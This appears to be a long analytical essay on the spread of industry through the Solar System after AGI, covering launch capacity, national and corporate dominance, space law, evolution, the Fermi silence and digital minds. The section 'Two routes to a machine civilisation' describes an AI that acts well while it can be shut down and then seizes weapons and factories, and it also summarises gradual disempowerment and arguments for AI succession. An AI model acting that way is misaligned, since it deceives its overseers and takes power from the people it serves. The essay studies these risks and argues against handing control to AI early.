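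Canales (2026) calculates in *Starmind* that SpaceX has approval or clearance for about 145 Starship launches a year, so those flights would take about 115 years. SpaceX itself says it will need thousands of launches a year to meet its goal of adding 100 billion watts of orbital computing annually. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, and cites four cost models in which computing in orbit costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as on the ground. The launch figures are hard to dispute, although Canales used to work for Viasat, which petitioned against the licence.

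Forethought is more optimistic about orbital data centres. A solar panel in the right orbit collects three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth. Solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on the ground if launches fell to about $250 a kilogram, and at about $50 it would be cheaper than any source on Earth. Cooling looks manageable, at 2–5% of the total cost. Chip failures are a bigger worry because nobody would replace the dead chips. Forethought assumes that about 9% would fail each year, which would mean launching around 40% more of the other equipment over five years. It concludes that, without transformative AI, orbital data centres probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but could house much of the computing capacity that companies build during the 2030s.

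Transformative AI might speed up or delay the spread of industry into the Solar System. It might cause a delay if companies racing to grow burned Earth's oil and gas first, because they could do so straight away.

Successful orbital data centres would make rockets cheaper and give companies practice at running large machines in space. They would not start the doublings, though, because every satellite would still come from a factory on Earth. The first real sign of self-replicating industry would be a factory on the Moon or an asteroid that made most of the parts for a second factory.

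### What forecasters expect

On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* In November 2025, the 46 people who had answered put the chance at 0.3%.

That is a small group, but the low number is consistent with Binder's estimates. If the first doubling of electricity takes four years, industry would still be almost entirely on Earth after five. Metaculus forecasters seem to have expected something similar. On a related question, their median estimate was that humanity would use about 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year five years after AGI, a little more than twice today's consumption. Neither forecast is much evidence about what would happen after 20 or 50 years.

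Hardly anyone has studied that longer period carefully. Epoch AI says people often debate how capable AI will become but almost never work out how hard it would be to build a particular technology with it. The only public example it could find that makes its assumptions about AI explicit was Binder's power system. Such calculations can be useful long before anyone builds the technology. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could travel into space, 41 years before one did. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples, and even a correct calculation of what is possible doesn't show when it will be built.

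On present evidence, industry could spread through much of the Solar System within decades of AGI if machines can copy their whole supply chain about once a year. Spreading that far within a few years looks very unlikely, because industry would have to double about every month from the start, in places where nobody has built a factory.

### Why the first settlers would probably be machines

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a spaceship carrying several couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-copying machine. But it would weigh thousands of tonnes and could accelerate only gently, and its crew would have to cope with social problems. Mining robots could start work without housing, farms or transport back to Earth.

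The human population also grows slowly. It took about 37 years to double from 2.5 billion to 5 billion. An industry that doubled every year would grow more than 100-billion-fold in that time, so human workers could make up only a tiny part of it.

People might still follow in large numbers, since trips within the Solar System are short enough, but they would probably move into places that machines had chosen and built. Some of the machines might also have interests of their own, which would make them more than tools. For journeys to other stars, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the first missions could carry no living people, only information and the equipment to start a new civilisation.

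## Whether one country or company could take most of the Solar System

Machines that spread through the Solar System would belong to someone, at least at first. If many countries and companies owned them, the outcome would depend on how those owners got along. If one owner had nearly everything, its values and system of government could shape the whole Solar System.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage peacefully, by growing until every other economy was tiny by comparison. People usually imagine an actor gaining such an advantage by force. Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leader from outgrowing them, and he describes his conclusions as tentative.

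### Outgrowing everyone else

In recent history, economies have doubled about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

AGI could change this. As Erdil and Besiroglu argued, growth in an automated economy could keep getting faster. Davidson illustrates this with a formula:

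Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is an economy's starting size, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k is a constant. Under this formula, an economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger of two economies has the higher rate.

Suppose k is 1/6000 and two economies that don't trade start at 60 and 40. At first they grow at about 1% and 0.7% a year, and the gap hardly seems to matter. It becomes overwhelming near the end:

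| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In year 100, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible because energy or materials would run short first. The argument therefore works only if growth becomes extremely fast before it reaches those limits. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years, and Binder's estimates suggest an automated economy could grow that fast.

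The formula also treats each country as if it grew on its own, but countries that trade grow together. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

Davidson thinks the US could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the US would produce about 73% of the total. This assumes that AI would do as much for the US as steam engines and factories did for Britain, and that it would do so before other countries caught up. China could also pass 50% if it led in AI. The US and its allies together already produce more than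 half.

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on others for some essential goods. For example, the most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the US would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build its own. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate better terms.

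But this reply depends on everyone losing the same fraction of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third of its old level while everyone else's fell only to two-thirds, the leader's share would drop from 60% to about 43%, and the others could then outgrow it.

Technology also spreads, which Davidson finds the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to invent. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the US for decades. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Spies and hackers can steal designs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

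To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales by American companies. Davidson expects those sales to go ahead by default. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by guiding, for example, German workers in German factories. Those factories could then make some of the first self-copying robots, which would build more robots in Germany. American companies might own many of the factories, but the machines would still be in Germany.

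He sees two situations in which a leader might make the effort to keep its technology to itself. A small group might seize power in the US and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Or the US and its allies might try to leave authoritarian countries behind, as they already do to some extent by restricting exports of AI chips.

A group of countries that outgrew the rest might set a precedent for some of its members to do the same to the others. If 51 of 100 equally rich people joined together and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. After seven such rounds, only two people would remain in the group. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a single country, whose government could stop part of the economy from breaking away, or a group united by an ideology such as democracy.

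He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group of allies has the best chance, since it already has enough output. But dozens of democracies would have to agree on how to share the Solar System, so their success would be very different from one government taking everything.

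### Whether a company could do it alone

A company would have a harder time than a country. In Davidson's scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It then has to use this lead to build factories and machines before a competitor catches up.

The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so no company could buy most of it. But if a company acquired $1 trillion of machines that could build more of themselves, it would have $512 trillion after nine doublings. If its monopoly on AI lasted only nine more months, the machines would have to double every month to reach that amount before the monopoly ended.

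Davidson originally thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, nine doublings would take nine years, and everyone else's capital would be growing too. He later found it more plausible, because AI that had already been through an intelligence explosion might design machines that multiply much faster. But the government would have plenty of time to notice and strong reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could also make weapons.

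### Claiming the Sun and the asteroids

Davidson's second argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Almost all the Sun's energy misses Earth, so a country that controlled most of that energy would have a far larger economy than everyone left on Earth combined.

How a country could get that much is less clear. If the US had 60% of world output, it might be able to claim only 60% of the Solar System's resources. Other countries would have a strong reason to resist if they thought the US would become powerful enough to dominate them. The US might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their independence, or it might get to the best resources first. Davidson doesn't try to settle which is more likely.

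Even if countries took resources in space in proportion to their economic output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is years ahead. If everyone stays on Earth, its technology eventually stops improving, and other countries catch up. But if everyone expands into space while the lead lasts, the leader gets 90% of the asteroids and sunlight. Other countries can still copy its technology later, but they will have only 10% of the resources to use it on.

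This makes timing very important. A rule that sounds fair, such as giving each country a share in proportion to its economy, would have very different results in 2030 and 2045 if one economy had pulled far ahead in between. The leader would also have to keep what it claimed, and whether it could would depend on how hard its territory was to take.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries build identical industries in space, but one starts earlier. If its lead is L and the doubling time is d, its industry will be 2^(L/d) times as large as the other's. With a one-year lead, it would be:

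- 15% larger if industry doubled every five years;
- twice as large if industry doubled every year;
- 4,096 times as large if industry doubled every month.

The ratio between the two countries' industries stays the same while both grow at the same rate. It matters most when they run out of room to grow. If both countries were mining Mercury and each took as much as its industry could use, a leader with twice as much industry would end up with about two-thirds of the planet, and one with 4,096 times as much would get 99.98%.

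Fast growth could therefore create the winner-takes-all race that Davidson was unsure about. But with a doubling time of one year, a country would need to start nearly seven years before its rivals to get 99% of Mercury. They could use that time to copy its machines, start with a larger factory or demand a share.

### Whether the contest would end on Earth

Jordan Stone, who proposed the three-stage contest for Earth, the Sun and the galaxy, thinks a head start in space could decide who controls the long-term future. Someone could win control of Earth by having the most powerful AI or by mastering self-copying machines, and control of the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm.

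Stone guesses that the contest for Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy almost none. He gives the galaxy so little weight because anyone who wanted it would do better to take the Sun first. A Dyson swarm could power fast probes to thousands of stars. Someone who set off for the nearest star without a swarm would have to travel slowly, and whoever controlled the Sun could interfere.

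Even a thousandth of the Sun's output is more than two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Stone therefore thinks that a country or company far behind its rivals on Earth could still overtake them by expanding into space first.

He gives several reasons why whoever starts first might stay ahead. A company could pass off the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, although he gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide a swarm this way, and he doesn't think it would stay hidden for long. Catching up would also be expensive. In his example, if someone spends $500 million to start a swarm, a rival who notices four years later has to spend $40 billion to draw level. Collectors close to the Sun could also shade those farther out, so the owner of the best design might eventually take most of the light.

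The costs in this example are doubtful. A large government could afford $40 billion, although it might not have enough rockets. At $1,500 a kilogram, $500 million would launch only about 330 tonnes, leaving nothing to pay for the machines. Shading could also help the latecomer if it developed collectors that could survive closer to the Sun, because it could then build inside the leader's swarm and capture the light first.

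One broader objection from critics is that rivals wouldn't wait. If industry doubled every month, a country that delayed for a year would miss 12 doublings. At 3% annual growth, the same increase would take about 280 years. No government that understood this would choose to delay, so a large gap would arise only if one country had technology that the others lacked.

Secrecy also looks implausible. Most of the technology for mining asteroids and making things from them doesn't exist yet, and the groups working on it are separate and poorly funded. Developing it quickly might take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be very hard to hide. Stone's scenario is easier to believe if a company first dominates asteroid mining openly and later starts building collectors for itself.

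Davidson suspects that dominance on Earth would come first, because industry could grow so much before it needed to leave the planet. If two countries' industries started at the same size, and one doubled every year while the other doubled every two years, the faster one would be ten times the size of the other by the time it had grown 100-fold. Earth has room for at least that much growth in energy use, as MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated, which supports Davidson's view. Stone replies that growth on Earth would eventually slow while growth in space continued, so a country that was losing on Earth could put all its resources into expanding in space.

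Space seems more likely to extend an existing lead than to reverse it, because the leader could also see the opportunity there and would have more factories, robots and rockets to send. A country that was behind overall but far ahead in rockets would have the best chance of overtaking the leader.

### America's lead in rockets

The US already leads the world in launches, total mass sent to orbit and number of satellites, according to *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Much of this lead comes from reusable rockets. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that launching a kilogram cost about $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle, and that SpaceX is aiming for around $10.

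In *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode from November, Davidson and former Forethought researcher Parrack discuss how SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying.

The figures in Fair Observer's *A Space Revolution Is Imminent* show how one company could take most of the Solar System. In its high-volume scenario for about 2030, Starship carries 100 to 150 tonnes per flight and flies 300 to 1,000 times a year, so it could launch 30,000 to 150,000 tonnes a year. China's Long March 5 could launch at most 500 tonnes a year and Europe's Ariane 6 about 260, so Starship would have 97.5% to 99.5% of the three rockets' combined capacity.

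These are ambitions for a rocket that has made only about four to six test flights a year. The comparison also leaves out China's other rockets. If the US launched 100,000 tonnes a year, it would lose its 99% share once everyone else together launched more than about 1,000 tonnes. A Chinese rocket as big as Starship could carry that much in ten flights, and China has already reached milestones in recovering its boosters. The US could therefore have overwhelming launch dominance for a few years without keeping it for decades.

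Most of the American lead also belongs to one company, SpaceX. Dreier (2026), in *Starship’s triumph and Vulcan’s failure*, describes how Starship's upper stage returned from orbit on 14 November and the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms. The next day, the competing Vulcan rocket failed to deliver 40 satellites for Amazon. A Blue Origin New Glenn rocket has exploded on its launch pad, and Rocket Lab has delayed its Neutron rocket until 2027.

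SpaceX has launched seven in ten NASA missions since 2020. It plans to retire its Falcon rockets once Starship is reliable, and Dreier reports that it has apparently stopped booking new commercial Falcon launches. He worries that it may prefer to launch its own data centres and leave other customers waiting. SpaceX could therefore slow its competitors just by using its rockets for itself.

*Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a working paper by Alessio Terzi and Stefano Marcuzzi, compares this situation with the age of the European East India Companies. Governments gave those companies special rights overseas, and the companies gained great market power and took on some of the powers of a state. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), which published the paper, explains that each successful launch makes SpaceX faster and cheaper, so its competitors fall further behind. No US administration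 has a strong incentive to restrain SpaceX, because that would slow the US in its race with China.

A government can also take power back from a company. Britain's East India Company came to rule much of India, but the British government took over in 1858. But that was more than 250 years after the company's founding, and a government would have much less time to act against a company whose factories doubled every year. For now, the US government has plenty of control over SpaceX, which needs its permission to launch rockets and operate satellites. SpaceX would have to become far less dependent on Earth before it could safely ignore the government.

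On Forethought's podcast, Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether the US could use its lead to shut rivals out of space. The US plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its missile-defence programme, and similar capabilities might be able to stop other countries from reaching orbit. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, using lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the US to build the capability but hold back from using it.

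Restraint would make sense because China and Russia have nuclear weapons and would probably treat a blockade of space as an attack. They might also fear that a system able to stop their rockets could stop their missiles, leaving them unable to deter a nuclear strike. That fear would give them a reason to act before the system was ready. But if the US were able to blockade space, other countries would have to take that into account even if it never did so. According to the podcast, this could shape a grand bargain between the US and China without any race into space.

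The US could also gain a great deal without excluding anyone. Forethought lists advantages of moving first, including access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to test and improve designs, and experience with robots in space. The most important may be the ability to make things from material already in space, because a country that can do this no longer has to launch everything from Earth.

This also limits how long launch dominance would matter. Suppose the US used 99% of the world's launch capacity to send up a factory, and China used the remaining 1%. The American factory would start out 99 times as large, a lead of about 6.6 doublings. If both doubled every year, China could make up the difference by starting six or seven years earlier. If China's factory started at the same time but doubled every ten months while the American one doubled every twelve, China would catch up in about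 33 years. A country with faster-growing factories could therefore eventually overtake one with more rockets, provided that asteroids and sunlight were still available.

### What space law allows

The main treaty on space, the Outer Space Treaty, dates from 1967, when only governments could reach orbit. The US, China and Russia have all joined it. It bans countries from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying a place, or in any other way. It also lets every country explore and use space freely, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do there.

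The Outer Space Treaty is unclear about who owns material that someone has dug up. In the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, the US allowed its own citizens to own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids or elsewhere in space. In the same Act, the US stated that it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body.

The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the US and seven other countries first signed in 2020, similarly state that extracting resources isn't necessarily national appropriation. They also provide for temporary safety zones, where operators share information to avoid interfering with each other. More than 50 countries have signed, but China and Russia have not.

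Supporters of this approach often compare mining in space with fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Critics reply that digging up a celestial body appropriates it by use. The amounts collected so far have been too small to force a decision. Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft brought back about five grams of asteroid and NASA's OSIRIS-REx about 120 grams, and there was little objection to either agency keeping its sample. A company that mined a whole asteroid could own every tonne of it without claiming the asteroid. The treaty, the Act and the Accords set no limit on how much one owner may take.

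The law on sunlight is even less clear. The treaty doesn't mention it, and the 2015 Act names water and minerals, but not light, as examples of space resources. Spacecraft operators have always collected sunlight without asking other countries for permission, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe does so in orbit around the Sun. A Dyson swarm would also collect sunlight there, but on a vastly larger scale.

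If one swarm shaded another, the owner of the first might break the treaty's requirement to show due regard for other countries' interests. The treaty also requires countries to consult one another before doing anything that could cause harmful interference. But it doesn't limit how much light one country may block, and no court can automatically hear the dispute. Ownership of the collectors could also be uncertain, because the treaty protects ownership of objects launched from Earth or built on a celestial body but doesn't clearly cover objects made in open space from asteroid metal.

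A country could take a very large share of the Solar System's resources without obviously breaking the law, as long as it never claimed the territory. It could also leave the Outer Space Treaty, which requires only a year's notice. That year would give other countries time to negotiate if industry doubled every five years, but if it doubled every month, the departing country's industry could grow about 4,000-fold before its obligations ended.

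## Which kinds of minds would inherit the Solar System

A country could own most of the asteroids without any of its citizens ever visiting them. The owners of the Solar System and the minds that live and work there could be different groups, and over millions of years newcomers could replace both. The main candidates are:

- people and their biological descendants, who might change themselves a great deal;
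- AI systems that follow human instructions and run industry for human owners;
- AI systems that have pushed humans aside and pursue their own goals;
- digital minds with interests and perhaps legal rights of their own, including copies of people;
- another species that evolves on Earth after humans die out;
- aliens who arrive from another star.

Some of these kinds of minds overlap. A copy of someone's brain running on a chip could count as both a human descendant and a digital mind. An AI system that works for a company today might own itself in fifty years.

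### Who might replace humans

MacAskill's estimates imply that if humans went extinct, this part of the universe probably wouldn't stay empty. If another species has a 50% chance of rebuilding civilisation, and aliens have a 50% chance of settling here if none does, the chance that neither happens is 25%. Preventing human extinction would then raise the chance of a civilisation here by 25 percentage points, not 100. If the replacements would be as good as humans on average, Forethought suggests that preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

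The cause of extinction matters, though. A pandemic could kill every person and spare most other mammals. An AI that killed everyone would probably remain afterward, and might leave no room for a new species.

The chance of another species rebuilding civilisation depends on how often evolution repeats itself. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life a million times and wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." Chance events, such as which mutation appears first, could make life evolve differently each time.

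Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, takes the opposite view and calls something very like a human "an evolutionary inevitability". His evidence is that separate lineages have repeatedly evolved similar traits. Flight evolved at least twice in the group of dinosaurs that includes birds, and some single-celled organisms have evolved a kind of camera eye.

Both sides have cited an experiment in which Richard Lenski's laboratory started 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and let them evolve in identical conditions. After more than 65,000 generations, only one had evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and reruns showed that the ability depended on particular earlier mutations. Conway Morris replies that most other microbes can use citrate anyway, so the accident mattered only to this population.

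*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many such studies and finds that evolution often repeats itself among close relatives, but less often among distant ones. For example, woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and aye-ayes use their fingers.

This helps MacAskill's case, because his replay would start with apes and monkeys still alive, not with the first cells. The new species would also only have to build a civilisation, not resemble *Homo sapiens*.

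### Whether human intelligence was a lucky accident

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken about half the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime to appear. Evolution and the aging of stars are unrelated processes, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence normally took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it normally took much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it.

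On this view, reaching human intelligence required one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If eight billion people each had an hour to open four combination locks, one after another, by guessing, and each lock took a day on average, only about a thousand people would succeed, and they would tend to open the last lock near the end of the hour. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* draws the same conclusion as Carter from Earth's history.

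In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) defends a revised version of the model. If there are n hard steps, the last one happens on average n/(n + 1) of the way through a planet's habitable period. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, which fits four steps. But Earth also needed time to change between steps, for example while oxygen built up in the air. Allowing 1.5 billion years for these delays reduces the number to two or three. Watson's candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the abilities that separate humans from other animals.

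Human extinction wouldn't undo the first two steps, since plants and animals would still be here, so only the last step would have to happen again. Watson considers that step unlikely because a technological species could have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. The air has reliably held enough oxygen for humans for only about 400 million years, so humans could not have lived during the first 91% of Earth's history. Human intelligence may also be less unusual than it looks. Crows and octopuses use tools, and human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives before our ancestors drove the others to extinction. If so, our disappearance could allow another species to evolve similar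 intelligence. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not disproved it.

Even if their explanation is right, there has been enough oxygen for 400 million years, and as far as anyone knows, only one species has built a civilisation in that time. We can't work out the odds from that one success, because we wouldn't be here to ask if it hadn't happened.

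Suppose Earth stays fit for complex life for another billion years, and a new civilisation is equally likely to appear at any time. The chance that one appears before the billion years are over exceeds 50% only if the average wait is less than about 1.4 billion years. If the last step is hard in Watson's sense, the average wait is longer than Earth's whole habitable period of about 5.7 billion years, and the chance is at most 16%. Giving equal weight to estimates of 16% and 90% results in an overall chance of 53%.

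MacAskill's estimate is therefore reasonable, but it depends on taking seriously the possibility that the last step was easy. Today's mammals also have a head start over the animals of 400 million years ago, which should raise the odds somewhat.

His estimate for aliens looks less secure. If intelligence failed to return to a planet full of mammals, that would suggest the last step to intelligence is hard everywhere, so aliens would probably be rarer. A 50% chance that they would settle here in that case seems high.

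### What an empty sky can tell us about AI

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI could be the reason. He thinks civilisations may develop dangerous AI before they can settle other planets, and so survive for only 100 to 200 years after they start sending radio signals.

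Garrett uses the Drake equation to check whether this fits the evidence. The equation estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending signals at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chances of habitable planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by how long civilisations last. With Garrett's optimistic figures, the number of civilisations is a hundredth of their average lifetime in years. A lifetime of 200 years gives only two civilisations, which astronomers could easily miss.

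But technological civilisations may be so rare that we would detect none even if AI had no effect on them. Garrett assumes a 10% chance that a suitable planet produces life, intelligence and technology, but acknowledges that biologists suggest far lower figures. If the chance were one in a million, there would be only about a 10% chance of finding even one other civilisation in the galaxy, even if each lasted a million years.

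It is also unclear why the AI would disappear. Garrett imagines a superintelligence releasing a deadly virus, but that would kill its makers and leave the AI running. He accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially good at spreading through space. A nuclear war started by AI weapons could destroy both the makers and the AI, but something like this would have to happen to almost every civilisation to explain why we haven't detected any.

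Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that AI-run civilisations would spread but be hard to see. Once their industry could maintain and extend itself away from home, they could send backups of their knowledge and biology to other stars with little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 million kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, which is as much as one square kilometre of space near Earth receives from sunlight in about nine hours. At that speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

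Ivliev expects a cautious AI to limit how often its probes copy themselves, avoid planets with life and use little power. He thinks humanity might be able to begin such a programme in 50 to 200 years. A civilisation could send out quiet probes while building a highly visible Dyson swarm at home, so his argument is weak evidence about what AI would do with the Solar System.

Ivliev thinks we would probably have found alien probes if an old civilisation of this kind had arisen within reach, since probes could cross the galaxy so quickly. But such civilisations might also send very few probes, send ones we can't yet detect, or all stay at home. He prefers the explanation that none arose nearby, because it doesn't require every civilisation to make the same choice.

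That inference is weak because hardly anyone has searched for small probes. Ivliev himself says quiet expansion may be hard to tell from no expansion. Mills and colleagues add that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, since they have searched so little of the sky.

Aliens who took over every planet they reached would have prevented humans from evolving, so we could only find ourselves in a place they hadn't reached, however common they were elsewhere. Searches for waste heat have found no galaxy that a civilisation has obviously filled with giant power stations, which is evidence that such civilisations are rare. But this evidence doesn't show whether AI destroyed other civilisations, made them quiet or had nothing to do with their rarity.

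### Two routes to a machine civilisation

Humans could lose control to AI suddenly or over many years. In a sudden takeover, developers would train an AI that ended up with goals they hadn't intended. It might behave well while people could still switch it off, then act against them once it expected to win. It could seize weapons, factories and computers, and people who got in its way might die even if it had no wish to harm them.

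*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower way that people could lose control to AI, without any rebellion. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, whose spending then helps determine what companies make. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even dictators need some public cooperation.

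If AI could do all these jobs better, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Those companies could also use their money to influence the laws and media that might otherwise protect people. Humans as a whole could lose control even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

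People might not notice at first that their share of income is shrinking, because they could still be getting richer. Suppose human income doubles over ten years while an AI-run economy doubles every year. If humans started with all the income, after a decade they would be twice as rich but receive only about 0.2% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford food or shelter.

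*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. Workers could strike or vote for limits while employers and politicians still needed them. But they would have to act early, because every job AI took over would weaken their position.

Gradual disempowerment might also leave a few people in charge. If shareholders or a dictator kept control of the AI, most of humanity could lose its influence without machines taking over. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone could closely supervise AI systems doing so much work so quickly, so even these people's control might eventually be little more than a formality.

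The argument is even stronger beyond Earth. A mine on Mercury would never have needed human workers, taxpayers or soldiers, so people couldn't rely on the machines' dependence to give them control. They would have to build that control in from the start.

### Whether AI successors would be worse

The harm from either route would depend on what the machines did afterward. Suppose a human-run future is worth 100. If an AI-run future would be worth 90, preventing a takeover gains only 10 in the long run. If the AI would cover the planets in useless machinery, its future is worth 0 and preventing the takeover gains 100. If it would create enormous suffering, the gain is more than 100. In every case, the people killed or forced from power would have suffered a terrible wrong.

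Kulveit and colleagues treat the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe. They measure how well a society works by whether humans get what they want, and say they aren't arguing about whether today's institutions are just. Someone who thought AI successors would use the Solar System better than humans could accept their predictions and still deny that this loss would be a catastrophe.

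Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and shouldn't fear it. He has since argued that the succession is inevitable because no one can make decisions for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He suggests that people could think of AI as their offspring and take pride in what it achieves.

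Even if Sutton is right that succession will happen, that doesn't make it good. His first reason could also stop being true if the main governments agreed on limits.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a better case for accepting AI successors. He points out that our biological descendants would also come to seem strange to us, just as we would seem strange to our distant ancestors. He sees AI systems as descendants too, because they would inherit much of human culture. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to AI only because it is unfamiliar, but people can accept that their descendants will be different and still worry about what those descendants will value.

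Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI to value almost nothing we would recognise as good. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can't reliably choose what an AI ends up wanting. Yudkowsky earlier argued that leaving out even one human value could ruin the future. For example, an AI with no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

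Soares has said he would welcome strange, flourishing successors, but he doesn't expect AI to become like that by default. So he and Hanson disagree about what AI would want as well as about what is good. Nobody has yet seen what a superintelligent AI would want, though how developers train it should affect that.

Others think the answer depends on whether the machines are conscious. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a technologically advanced civilisation might contain nobody able to enjoy it. If AI systems feel nothing, a Solar System left to them might be worth very little, even if they write poetry and keep their promises. If they do feel, their happiness and suffering could matter as much as ours. But consciousness wouldn't be enough to make the future good, because conscious machines could be cruel or miserable. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in AI.

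This uncertainty is a reason not to hand over control to AI soon. People who stayed in charge could still choose AI successors in a thousand years, but AI that had taken over might never give control back. Waiting would do harm if humans used their power to keep out better successors forever, but a mistaken early handover would probably be harder to correct.

### How early choices about digital minds could shape the population

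Digital minds could outnumber humans even if no AI ever took over. If each needed 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a small electric heater, a millionth of the Sun's output could run about 46 million of them for every person alive today. If they were conscious, their fate would matter far more in total than that of biological humans.

Whether digital minds that feel ever exist may depend on early decisions. Companies could build AI systems that do useful work without feeling anything, if someone learned how to tell which systems feel. They could also create minds that feel, for customers who want realistic companions or who want to live on as digital copies. A ban on creating such minds would be easier to introduce before millions of people had digital friends or relatives.

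Developers could also choose what these minds want. A worker that loves mining might be happier than one that wants to leave, but its agreement wouldn't show that it was treated fairly, because its developer designed it to agree. According to Forethought, most future beings will probably be AI, so if later developers copied the first developers' choices, those choices could affect most of the population.

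Property rights would determine who benefits. If digital minds could own what they earned, they might soon own most of the industry they ran. Otherwise, human owners could keep the profits from the work of trillions of digital minds, much as slaveholders kept the profits from the work of the people they enslaved. But letting machines that feel nothing own property could move most of the Solar System's wealth to owners who can't benefit from it.

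*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on laws about digital beings' rights and about property claims in space. Those laws would affect each other, because under a rule that let anyone claim an asteroid, a million copies of one AI could claim a million asteroids if each copy counted as a person.

Voting raises the same problem. If an AI and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, they could outnumber humanity in about 33 days, given enough computers. With one vote per copy, whoever owned the most hardware could win every election. Governments could make all the copies of a mind share one vote, but they would have to decide when two copies had become different people. Denying all digital minds a vote would avoid these problems, but might leave almost everyone in the Solar System without a vote.

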